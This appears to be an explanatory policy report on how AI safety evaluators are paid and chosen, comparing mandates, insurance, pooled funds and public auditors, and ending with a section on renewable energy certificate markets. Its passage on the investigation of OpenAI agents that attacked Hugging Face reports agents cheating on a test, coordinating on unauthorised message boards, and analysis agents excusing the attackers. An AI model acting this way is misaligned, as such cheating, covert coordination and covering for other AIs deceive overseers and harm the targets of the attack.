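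The effect could be weaker in AI evaluation. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, but no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms, whereas frontier AI has a handful of experienced evaluators. There may also be less to gain, because Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers before the trial and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same. The trial is most relevant to compliance audits and to tests that a second team can repeat.

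### How AI evaluators get their money

The best-known evaluators have opposite policies on payment. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder, describes an earlier policy under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

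Apollo Research generally charges developers the market rate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the fee can't depend on the result, staff with a financial interest in a developer stay out of that developer's evaluation, and Apollo refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates. Income from fees can grow with the amount of evaluation work, which donations may not do, but Apollo would lose more income if a client left.

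METR does receive material support from developers, who give it free computing credits for using their models. These gifts can be large. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole one of its access keys and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had supplied for free. METR didn't notice, partly because its own experiments use so many credits that strange errors and usage limits seemed normal.

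#### The credits for the OpenAI investigation

Free credits became controversial after METR and Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI to have AI agents read the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack, did most of the reading. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) complained that the same company was the investigation's subject, its funder and the supplier of its tool.

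The choice of tool may have mattered more than the money. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the agents doing the analysis sometimes made excuses for the agents under investigation. One suggested that a colleague had been too hard on an attacker, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was a message board where the attacking agents were plotting. The investigators found no specific evidence that the analysis agents did this deliberately, but couldn't rule it out. Another company's model might have been more detached, though using it would presumably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

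OpenAI's control over access was probably a more serious constraint than either. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The investigation did not cover whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. Almost all the data came from 7–13 July, although OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

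The investigators still published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI, although the arrangement limited where they could look. Their analysis, which ran to 91 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had helped each other cheat on a test and 700 had joined the attack.

### Goodwill, and what a mandate changes

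An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs its cooperation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post, argued that OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by refusing future access, withdrawing free credits or inviting nobody to investigate the next incident. The commenter praised the investigators' work but wanted a law requiring companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

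In its early-2026 review of four companies' internal AI agents, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its confidential information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced this decision and gave it a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. None of these choices is scandalous, and METR stands by its conclusions, but readers could learn little from the review about which company was the most careless.

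Supporters of mandates can reply that only voluntary evaluation has this weakness. Under a mandate like the one in Illinois, the developer can't withdraw and the auditor has a legal right to documents, so the auditor no longer has to be agreeable to get access.

The reply is only partly right, because the developer still chooses the evaluator. A mandate would require developers to have an evaluator, but it wouldn't stop them from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. Evaluators would also have more to lose by being strict, since the whole field would have steady customers. And a right to documents is of limited use to an evaluator that can't afford the computing power to analyse them, so a mandate would also need to settle who supplies that power and whether the evaluator can choose the model it uses.

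### Four ways to break the link

Legislators have little experience to draw on. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator asked Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. The main proposals for AI differ in who chooses the evaluator and in the consequences of a wrong verdict.

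| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Cost of wrongly passing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The regulator | The developer or a common pool, at a fixed rate | The evaluator may lose future assignments, if someone checks its work |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly | The evaluator may lose future work from the fund |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer pays claims, up to the policy's limit |
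| Public evaluators | The government does the work | Taxpayers or an industry fee | The agency faces public criticism |

#### Assignment by the regulator

Under this remedy, the regulator keeps a list of qualified evaluators and assigns one to each developer, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The developer can't dismiss an evaluator for a harsh report, so a reputation for leniency brings in no business. The system is cheap to administer, but the evaluations would probably cost more than they do now, because the regulator has to set a fee that covers proper work. In Gujarat the fixed fee was nearly double what plants had been paying.

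The main difficulty with assigning evaluators is matching their expertise to the work. Any certified firm could measure the wastewater from a dye works, but a lottery might send cybersecurity specialists to judge a model's biology safeguards. The regulator would have to choose by expertise, and in a field this small there might be only one or two candidates, whom the developer could easily predict and befriend. Developers will also object to giving evaluators they didn't choose access to their secrets. A regulator could let them reject an evaluator for a good reason, such as weak security, but any right of refusal would bring back some of the pressure on evaluators to please developers.

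#### A pooled assessment fund

A fund, rather than the regulator, can choose the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, top companies were spending $19–100 billion a year, so each would have paid roughly $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the qualifications for assessors, and select and pay them. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

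Funding would grow with the industry, and no assessor would depend on a single client. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competitors who pool resources may raise antitrust concerns, which is one reason for putting a nonprofit in charge. They also say funding isn't enough without access, professional rules and good governance.

The fund's dependence on its donors is harder to deal with. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the founders together and provide the first money. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessment can stop paying, and the fund's managers will know this. The contributors might also all prefer lenient assessments, even if none can choose its own assessor. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving, and government appointments to the board would reduce their influence, but the fund would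 then differ little from having the regulator assign assessors. Rotation is a weaker protection than it sounds, since false reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite its three-year limit.

#### Compulsory liability insurance

Weil would replace IVOs with insurers. The law would require each frontier developer to carry insurance against the harm it causes to others. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and could make coverage conditional on fixing a problem. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little and lose the client if it charged too much. Weil models the proposal on car insurance, which nearly every US state requires drivers to carry against harm to others. Car insurers also fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

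The developer would still choose its insurer, so the insurer would still want to be hired again, but it would have its own capital at risk. The government would only have to set the amount of coverage and check that insurers could pay, which takes much less knowledge of AI than judging a safety framework. Developers would pay for this through their premiums, and Weil accepts that a high enough premium might force a company to slow down or change direction.

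Critics doubt that insurers can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Insurers can look at a model's capabilities, test results and uses, and charge more when these are unclear, which would reward developers for being transparent. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company, with a new assessment after a major change such as a new training run.

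The largest disasters are a bigger problem, because no insurer could pay for them. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of coverage, and a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payout is only $10 million. If the same developer has a 5% chance each year of causing a $500 million cyberattack, the insurer's expected payout for that is $25 million. The insurer would therefore have more reason to worry about the cyberattack, even though the catastrophe's expected harm is 40 times greater. Experience wouldn't correct a bad estimate either. If the insurer put the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000, its estimate would be ten times too low, but there would still be a 99% chance that no catastrophe happened within a decade to reveal the error.

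Weil concedes that a premium can't price these extreme risks and suggests other tools. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and face liability for false ones. All frontier developers could share the cost of a disaster that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do, and the government could cover part of the losses, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Weil adds that many precautions, such as better security and closer monitoring of agents, reduce small and large risks alike. That is plausible for the failures in the Hugging Face case, but less clear for a danger that causes no small losses before a large one, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon.

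#### Public evaluators

Government examiners don't depend on developers for business, and other high-risk industries already use them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids.

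Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the industry could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the auditor must see sensitive information, and checking compliance is expensive. They are also more involved when a few companies dominate the market. In aviation, public bodies help design the audits, collect evidence and judge it. For radio devices, where the potential harm is lower and there are far more products to test, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government supervises them.

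Frontier AI has several of the features associated with public auditing. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could do most audits of company governance and security, as well as simpler tests that need only the model's answers. Stein and colleagues would also let government-appointed specialists do sensitive work. These specialists would still want to be reappointed, but their client would be the government, which presumably wants accurate results.

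The FRONTIER Act fits this advice for compliance audits but not for the adequacy assessment, which requires the most judgement about uncertain and severe risks. The comparison suggests giving that assessment to a public or publicly appointed examiner instead of an IVO that the developer selects.

But the nine cases are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial. Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing and didn't measure how well it works, so the pattern shows what governments have usually chosen, and they may have chosen badly. Nine industries are also too few to separate the effect of risk from that of history or politics.

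The main drawback of direct public auditing would be the number of staff it needs. Stein and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,800 public auditing staff in aviation and 1,200 in medical devices, but fewer than 30 in accounting and radio devices, where private firms do most of the auditing. They roughly estimate that direct public auditing of advanced AI could take hundreds of people in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. A government couldn't hire that many quickly without taking most of the field's specialists.

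An AI regulator that runs safety evaluations itself might not need to keep all of them permanently. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation and medical devices, public bodies learned enough from their continued access to companies to write more standard guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. An AI regulator could likewise test for the most dangerous capabilities itself at first, then hand over each test to private auditors once it knew what a competent result looked like.

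## Does competition among evaluators raise or lower standards?

A government that relies on private evaluators has to decide whether they should compete for clients. Competition normally gives buyers better service at a lower price. But a developer that buys an evaluation may mainly want to pass, and evaluators could then compete by lowering their standards. People who favour competition include a defence against this danger in each of their proposals.

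### The case for a market

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the goals of regulation, license several private regulators to meet them, and require companies to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy these services. The paper's main argument is that a market would attract investment in tools for overseeing AI. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on these tools, and Hadfield and Clark think governments are badly suited to the risky research needed to improve them. In a market, an engineer who found a new way to attack a model's safeguards could leave the laboratory, raise money and sell the method as a service to every developer.

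Licensed private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because the licence would set that standard for all of them. If a government set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, a lenient regulator would lose its licence when its clients' cars exceeded that rate. Its rivals would also have a reason to expose its leniency.

Frontier AI has no safety measure equivalent to a crash rate. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a market in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A government expert group would license testing companies whose work "warrants high confidence" that attackers couldn't use the model this way. The experts would have to judge the companies' methods, because there would be no attacks to count. A company with weak methods and a persuasive application might get a licence and could then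 still compete on leniency.

Another difficulty is that there are only a handful of frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, but with so few developers it could end up with more regulators to watch than companies. They accept that two or three developers couldn't support a competitive market. They hope that private regulators licensed in many countries would find more customers, but mostly the same few companies sell frontier models everywhere.

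*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards, certify developers that meet them and audit those developers every year. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of a model couldn't sue a certified developer. A fraud victim would have no claim against the company whose model wrote the fraudster's emails, just as victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. The protection wouldn't cover developers that behaved recklessly or deceitfully, or harm from a company's own use of a model, such as an escape during internal testing.

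To deter leniency, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations, which would end the protection of every developer it certified, including those that followed the rules. Developers should therefore avoid a body with a reputation for laxity, but whether they do depends on how likely they think revocation is. If the protection is worth $100 million to a developer and a lax body saves it $5 million a year, the threat works only if the developer puts the yearly chance of revocation above 5%. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so the chance may be lower than that. Developers might also feel safer with a lax body that most of the industry uses, because the commission might well hesitate to expose so many companies to lawsuits at once.

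Ball wrote the proposal as a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that is behind California's SB 813 and turned these ideas into model legislation for IVOs. Under that model, the state is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom by approving only organisations with sound methods and real independence, and by withdrawing approval from any that perform badly, as Connecticut can in its pilot. An earlier draft of California's bill offered certified developers a legal presumption, a milder form of Ball's protection, but the state dropped it. A developer there would therefore have little to lose if its IVO was lax.

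### Paying for catches or for vigilance

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model of a regulatory market to find out how a government should reward private regulators. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each regulator first decides whether to pay for good testing tools and staff. In the main example, these cost the regulator 1 unit of profit and let it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator without them never catches one.

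Companies then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but runs a 60% risk of a disaster that makes it lose the prize. An unsafe company caught by a regulator must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Companies can see what their regulator has chosen before they decide how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, meaning safe only under a good regulator.

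The government offers a reward of 1.2 units as either a bounty or a vigilant incentive. It gives a bounty to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. It gives a vigilant incentive to every regulator, but takes it back from any that missed an unsafe company. The regulators' profits are as follows.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant incentive, good regulator | Vigilant incentive, poor regulator |
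|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditionally safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies do best by being conditionally safe whenever good testing is enough to deter them. A good regulator then has no unsafe companies to catch, so it earns no bounty, however large, and loses the 1 unit it spent. With a vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its 1.2 units and makes a profit of 0.2, while a poor regulator has to give the money back.

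In general, the vigilant payment *g* has to satisfy *g*(1 − *q*²) > *c*, where *c* is the extra cost of good testing and *q* is the poor regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The *q* is squared because two companies are racing and the regulator has to catch both. Here *q* is zero and *c* is 1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

Bova and colleagues then calculated what happens over time if regulators and companies copy their more successful peers. Under bounties, no regulator ends up investing in good tests, and companies behave as if there were no regulators. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invest. Once companies have become safe out of habit, a regulator with poor tests earns 1.2 units and one with good tests only 0.2, so regulators cut back on investment and unsafe behaviour can return.

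A licence works like a vigilant incentive, since an evaluator keeps its income unless someone finds that it missed a fault. A reputation system that gave the most trust to evaluators that caught the most faults would in effect be a bounty, which Bova and colleagues advise against. Planted faults would avoid this problem because they let a regulator measure an evaluator's skill even when companies are behaving well.

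Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The government deters more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down when the risk is so low that society would prefer them to hurry. The market does better on balance because its regulators stop investing when they can't deter anyone. This advantage matters less for frontier AI. Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the possible harm to outsiders is large enough, and legislators are writing frontier AI mandates because that harm could be very large.

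The model also leaves out the main worry about competition, which is that companies will shop for a lenient regulator. Companies in the model can't choose their regulator because each is matched with one. The model includes no bribery or capture, and the reward comes from the government. Bova and colleagues expect that companies in an open market would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably.

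In the model, the government always finds out when a regulator has missed an unsafe company, which makes it a better inspector than the regulators it pays. If it discovered only one miss in ten, a regulator that tests poorly would usually keep its payment, and the payment would have to exceed 10 units instead of 1 to make good testing worthwhile. If companies also rewarded a lenient regulator with 4 units of extra business, the payment would have to exceed 50.

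### Audits and fines in an AI supply chain

Competition among AI companies can also affect safety, whatever their evaluators do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. An accident, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little because its fees don't fully reflect how much its safety work benefits everyone else.

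In this model, an audit that holds the supplier to a minimum standard never lowers total safety, but it may not raise it either. If an agency wants safety training worth 1,000 examples and the supplier's work counts for 600, the agency adds 400. If an audit pushes the supplier to 800, the agency adds only 200 and the total stays the same. The agency's system becomes safer only if the standard is above 1,000. Higher fines for accidents increase total investment because each accident then costs more. But audits and fines both reduce profits, and a very strict rule could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

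These results have little bearing on frontier audits. Tsoy covers fairly minor errors and excludes catastrophic risk. The analysis also assumes perfect enforcement, so in it no evaluator is lenient and no audit misses anything.

### Emissions tests in New York

The best evidence on competing inspectors comes from vehicle emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to do the tests, and owners choose which garage to use. The garages can't compete on the price of the test, but they can offer an easy pass, and a grateful customer may come back for servicing and repairs worth thousands of dollars a year. A mechanic can make temporary adjustments to a dirty car or test a cleaner car in its place. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail.

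Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 New York facilities and found that facilities with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars. Leniency rose with each extra competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. New facilities, which had few customers and poor odds of survival, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

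Cars built before 1996 get a tailpipe test that mechanics can manipulate, while newer cars get a computer check. Bennett and colleagues found that competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate. The study wasn't an experiment, and areas with many garages might have cleaner cars, but that wouldn't explain this difference. Facilities with more competitors were also more likely to lose a customer after failing the car. Competition had less effect where customers were less likely to leave.

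The number of IVOs in a market would probably fall within the range where extra competitors still made garages more lenient. Connecticut, for example, can approve up to five. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, because a garage can cheat in a few minutes with no witnesses, whereas an IVO has to produce a report that others can examine. AI evaluators can also compete on price. On the other hand, losing one customer matters little to a garage that has many, while a single frontier developer might provide half of an IVO's income.

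### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until Fitch grew into a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's growth to test whether competition improved the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P.

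The ratings rose as competition increased, but they became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded and less able to predict which borrowers would default. The loss of predictive power is the strongest evidence that the ratings got worse. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but the ratings should then have predicted defaults as well as before.

Fitch didn't gain customers at random, however. If it grew fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons, those changes would look like effects of competition in a simple comparison. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question with this problem in mind and considered the rival view that agencies won't risk their reputations by inflating ratings. The credit-rating evidence is therefore less secure than the evidence from New York's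 garages.

Reputation doesn't always discourage leniency, though. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), an earlier version of their proposal, Clark and Hadfield cite research finding that after errors forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, it recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. The borrowers who paid for ratings had reason to prefer S&P for this, even though investors had reason to trust it less.

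### When competition helps

Competition is safer when the regulator can see how good each evaluator's work is. A 2006 law gave US financial regulators more power over credit rating agencies but barred them from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so they could do little about bad ratings. Clark and Hadfield describe a more promising arrangement for medical devices, in which Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit from a private organisation. Officials watch the auditors at work during some of these audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when 14 organisations had full or provisional approval to do the audits. This growth shows that manufacturers like having one audit instead of several, but it isn't evidence that the audits are rigorous, and Clark and Hadfield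 thought it was too early to tell.

The regulator must also be able to revoke a licence without causing serious disruption. From the 1970s, American rules for banks, insurers and pension funds increasingly relied on ratings from approved agencies. By the time the ratings proved unreliable, so much depended on them that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hard to believe. An IVO could become just as difficult to remove if insurers, government buyers and several states' laws all came to rely on its reports.

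A regulator can't credibly threaten to remove an evaluator unless others could take over its clients. If three evaluators share the work equally and the regulator removes one, the other two must each take on 50% more. With ten evaluators, the remaining nine would each take on only 11% more. Evaluators of frontier AI probably have little spare capacity, although some of the removed evaluator's staff could move to the others. Licensing many evaluators may not be enough if a few have most of the clients. The United States had ten approved credit-rating agencies when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but Moody's and S&P still dominated the market. Clark and Hadfield suggest limiting market share if necessary.

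More evaluators would make it easier to remove a bad one, but New York's experience suggests they would also be more lenient if developers could choose among them and the regulator couldn't see the quality of their work. The regulator could avoid this trade-off by licensing several evaluators and assigning them to developers itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The evaluators would then compete for the regulator's approval, and the regulator could give more work to those that did best on planted faults and repeat tests.

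## How do tradable certificates work in renewable energy law?

A renewable portfolio standard (RPS) is a law that requires companies selling electricity to homes and businesses to cover a minimum share of their sales with renewable power. Twenty-seven US states and the District of Columbia have one, as Barbose (2026) reports in *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards*, a yearly review by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most of these laws are more than ten years old, and 16 will eventually require at least half of sales to be renewable.

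A supplier meets this requirement with renewable energy certificates (RECs), one for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it has to cover. Electricity from every plant mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace a wind farm's output to a particular customer. The wind farm can therefore sell its electricity to one buyer and its RECs to another. If it needs $70 per MWh to break even but can sell the electricity for only $45, a REC price of $25 makes up the difference.

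In states where customers can choose their electricity supplier, suppliers mostly buy RECs separately from power. In states where one utility serves everybody, the utility usually buys both together under long-term contracts with renewable plants.

### From the meter to retirement

A plant's owner first registers it with a regional registry, an electronic system of accounts. WECC, which runs the registry for the western grid, says registration doesn't make a plant eligible for any state's programme. Each state decides eligibility for itself. Massachusetts also requires the grid operator or an independent meter reader to verify how much the plant generates.

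The registry then issues one REC for each whole MWh. In the western system, every REC has a unique serial number and records the month of generation. NEPOOL's *GIS Operating Rules* (2017), which govern the New England registry, let fractions of a MWh accumulate until they make a whole one, so a household solar system that generates 0.4 MWh a month can still earn RECs. Large plants and small solar systems use the same registry, NEPOOL GIS, which lists about 170,000 generators and issued nearly 15.7 million RECs for the first quarter of 2026.

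The owner can sell a REC to a supplier or to a trader who resells it. The registry then moves the REC from the seller's account to the buyer's. To count a REC towards its obligation, the supplier retires it, which permanently removes it from circulation. After that, the supplier can't move it, even to another of its own accounts.

### What a supplier owes

The number of certificates a supplier owes each year is

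certificates owed = required share × annual sales in MWh.

The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard*, the regulation for newer plants, sets the share of retail sales that suppliers must cover with certificates. The share rose from 1% in 2003 to 27% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. It will reach 40% in 2030 and then grow by one percentage point a year unless the law changes. Retail sales in 2025 were 44,832,782 MWh, according to the department's *Notices and Updates*, so suppliers together owed about 12.1 million certificates.

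Suppose a supplier sells 10 million MWh under a 30% standard. It owes 3 million RECs but holds only 2.6 million. If RECs cost $20 each, buying the missing 400,000 will cost $8 million. Many states also let a supplier make a buyout payment, or alternative compliance payment, which is a fixed sum paid to the government for each missing certificate. At $50 per certificate, this would cost $20 million, so the supplier will buy the RECs.

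Trading has to continue after the year ends, because suppliers don't know their final sales until then and the registry needs time to process meter readings. In New England, the registry issues RECs for October to December on 15 April, and trading continues until 15 June. Massachusetts suppliers must file their accounts by 1 July. A representative of the supplier certifies that nobody has used the same certificates elsewhere, and can face fines or prison for giving false information. State officials can inspect the supplier's records and visit its offices.

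A supplier with more RECs than it needs can often save, or "bank", the surplus. Massachusetts lets a supplier use banked RECs in either of the next two years, but limits the amount banked to 30% of what the supplier owed in the year of generation. The supplier in the example could bank up to 900,000 RECs in a better year. Banking protects suppliers against a year with little wind, but it also lets a state meet a rising target for a while without a matching rise in generation. Barbose finds that some states and utilities have recently met their targets from banked stockpiles.

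In Massachusetts, if a supplier neither provides certificates nor makes the buyout payment, the state can publish a notice naming the supplier, and regulators can take action against its licence. Competitive suppliers must also provide a financial guarantee of up to $1 million that the state can collect. At the current buyout payment of $40 per certificate, the maximum guarantee covers only 25,000 missing certificates. States without a buyout payment may grant a waiver, postpone the shortfall to a later year or impose a penalty.

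### Why the buyout caps the price

No supplier has a reason to pay $55 for a REC if it can meet the same obligation with a $50 buyout payment. The buyout payment therefore caps the REC price, which limits how much the standard can add to customers' bills. The cap also limits how much new generation the standard can support. A plant that needs $60 per REC to cover its costs won't get built if the cap is $50, unless it has another source of income.

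Below the ceiling, the price depends mostly on scarcity. Suppose suppliers must retire 100 RECs this year, and nobody can bank any. If only 99 exist, some supplier will have to make the buyout payment, and suppliers will bid the price up to nearly that amount. If 101 exist, one will be left over and worthless, so its owner will accept almost any price and other sellers will have to match it. A small change in supply can move the price from nearly the buyout payment to nearly zero.

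Banking makes these swings smaller. Suppose traders see a 50% chance of a shortage next year, which would raise the price of a REC to the $50 buyout, and expect RECs to be nearly worthless otherwise. A banked REC is then worth about $25 today, ignoring interest.

Market conditions vary widely between regions. Prices for the main type of REC in New England have stayed close to $40, just below the buyout payments in the larger state markets. In PJM, a grid that covers 13 states and the District of Columbia, prices fell by about $10 in the first half of 2025 and ended the year around $25. They fell partly because New Jersey froze its 2026 requirement at the 2025 level, which reduced demand without changing the supply of renewable power. Solar certificates are heavily oversupplied in New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Virginia.

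A state can run short of certificates if its buyout payment is lower than a neighbour's. New Jersey has traditionally charged $50 per MWh, according to New Jersey's Clean Energy Program. The Clean Air Task Force's *Maryland Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2025) lists Maryland's main fee as falling to $22.35 per MWh from 2030. The owner of a wind farm eligible in both states would then earn more by selling certificates to a New Jersey supplier willing to pay $30 than to a Maryland supplier, which could pay the $22.35 fee instead. Barbose attributes large shortfalls in Maryland and Delaware to low buyout payments.

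These suppliers still comply with the law, because it allows them to meet the obligation by paying. If every supplier in the worked example had the same shortfall and paid the buyout, all would comply, but they would retire certificates for only 26% of sales instead of 30%. Massachusetts uses the money to support new renewable plants or fund projects that reduce emissions or customers' costs, so the payments may still lead to some renewable power later.

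Legislators have to weigh the cost to customers against the incentive to build. Massachusetts cut its main buyout payment from $71.57 in 2020 to $40 in 2023. Barbose estimates that the cost of complying with these standards averages about 5% of electricity bills, but is less than 1% in seven states and more than 10% in four others.

### What makes the certificates tradable

A state can let one supplier use another company's certificates because meters can measure the electricity, units of electricity are nearly equal wherever a plant produces them, and a registry prevents suppliers from using the same certificate twice.

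Because a plant's output is metered, there is little room to dispute how much it generated. New England's rules for plants that report their own meter data generally require meters to be accurate within 0.5% for plants above one megawatt of capacity, and within 2% for the smallest systems. For a wind farm generating 100,000 MWh a year, an error within 0.5% would create or lose at most 500 RECs. M-RETS usually requires someone unaffiliated with the plant's owner to report the readings. An affiliated utility can report them only if the person reporting has no power to transfer or retire that plant's certificates.

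Some certificates depend on more than a meter reading. A meter can measure the electricity from a plant that burns wood, but it can't establish where the wood came from, so Massachusetts uses separate fuel certificates. The state also requires many plants that burn plant material or waste to emit at least 50% less greenhouse gas over 20 years than an efficient gas plant. Calculating that reduction requires assumptions that aren't needed to meter a wind farm's output. In a separate Massachusetts scheme for useful heat, some small systems receive certificates for projected output.

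Registries control each certificate from issue to retirement to prevent double use. Plants must report all the output from a registered meter, so an owner can't register half with one system and sell the same half elsewhere. M-RETS also locks the recorded reason for each retirement, so a utility can't retire a REC to meet its obligation and later change the record to support a customer's claim. A utility that makes a mistake can ask for a correction, but the registry refuses if there is any chance of a double claim. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 194-40-400* requires utilities to show that they have retired their RECs in the western registry under the correct category.

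An ordinary annual standard counts all certificates equally, even though power is more useful at some times than at others. A solar plant may generate at noon, when the grid already has plenty of power, while a wind farm may generate on a winter evening, when the alternative is an old gas plant. RTO Insider's *NEPOOL Participants Committee Votes to Support Hourly GIS Tracking* reports that New England's electricity market participants voted to allow the transfer of hourly certificates, which would let buyers pay more for power generated at a particular time.

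### Tiers, age and location

If all RECs count equally, suppliers buy the cheapest ones, so a state that wants local rooftop solar or a new offshore wind industry won't necessarily get it. Many states therefore divide the obligation into tiers, also called classes or carve-outs, and require a certain number of certificates from each.

Under the 2026 schedule in the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Introduction to the Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard*, a supplier with 10 million MWh of sales would have the following obligations.

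| Source | Required share | Certificates owed |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 8.00% | 800,000 |
| Geothermal systems built after 2022 | 0.50% | 50,000 |
| Offshore wind | 2.61% | 261,000 |
| Other Tier 1 sources | 26.89% | 2,689,000 |
| Tier 2 sources | 2.50% | 250,000 |
| Total | 40.50% | 4,050,000 |

Each tier can have its own buyout payment. In Massachusetts, the 2026 payment is $40 for the main class of newer plants, $35 for the class that includes older ones, and $232 for the remaining solar programme. Solar certificates there can therefore sell for several times as much as wind certificates, though each represents the same amount of electricity.

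Age rules are meant to keep certificates from going to plants that would have run anyway. An old hydroelectric plant has already recovered most of its construction costs, so paying it for certificates may only increase its owner's profit. A plant generally qualifies for the main Massachusetts class only if it started operating after 31 December 1997. An older plant can earn certificates in this class only for additional output from new capacity or better equipment. The rules also exclude hydroelectric plants that use a dam built after that date, because legislators wanted more renewable power but also wanted to limit the environmental damage from producing it.

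Location rules restrict where a plant can be. A state may want cleaner local air, local jobs or power that can reach its customers, and a distant wind farm may provide none of these. New Jersey's Clean Energy Program accepts certificates for its main class only from plants that generate within PJM or deliver power into it. Massachusetts requires off-grid plants to be in the state.

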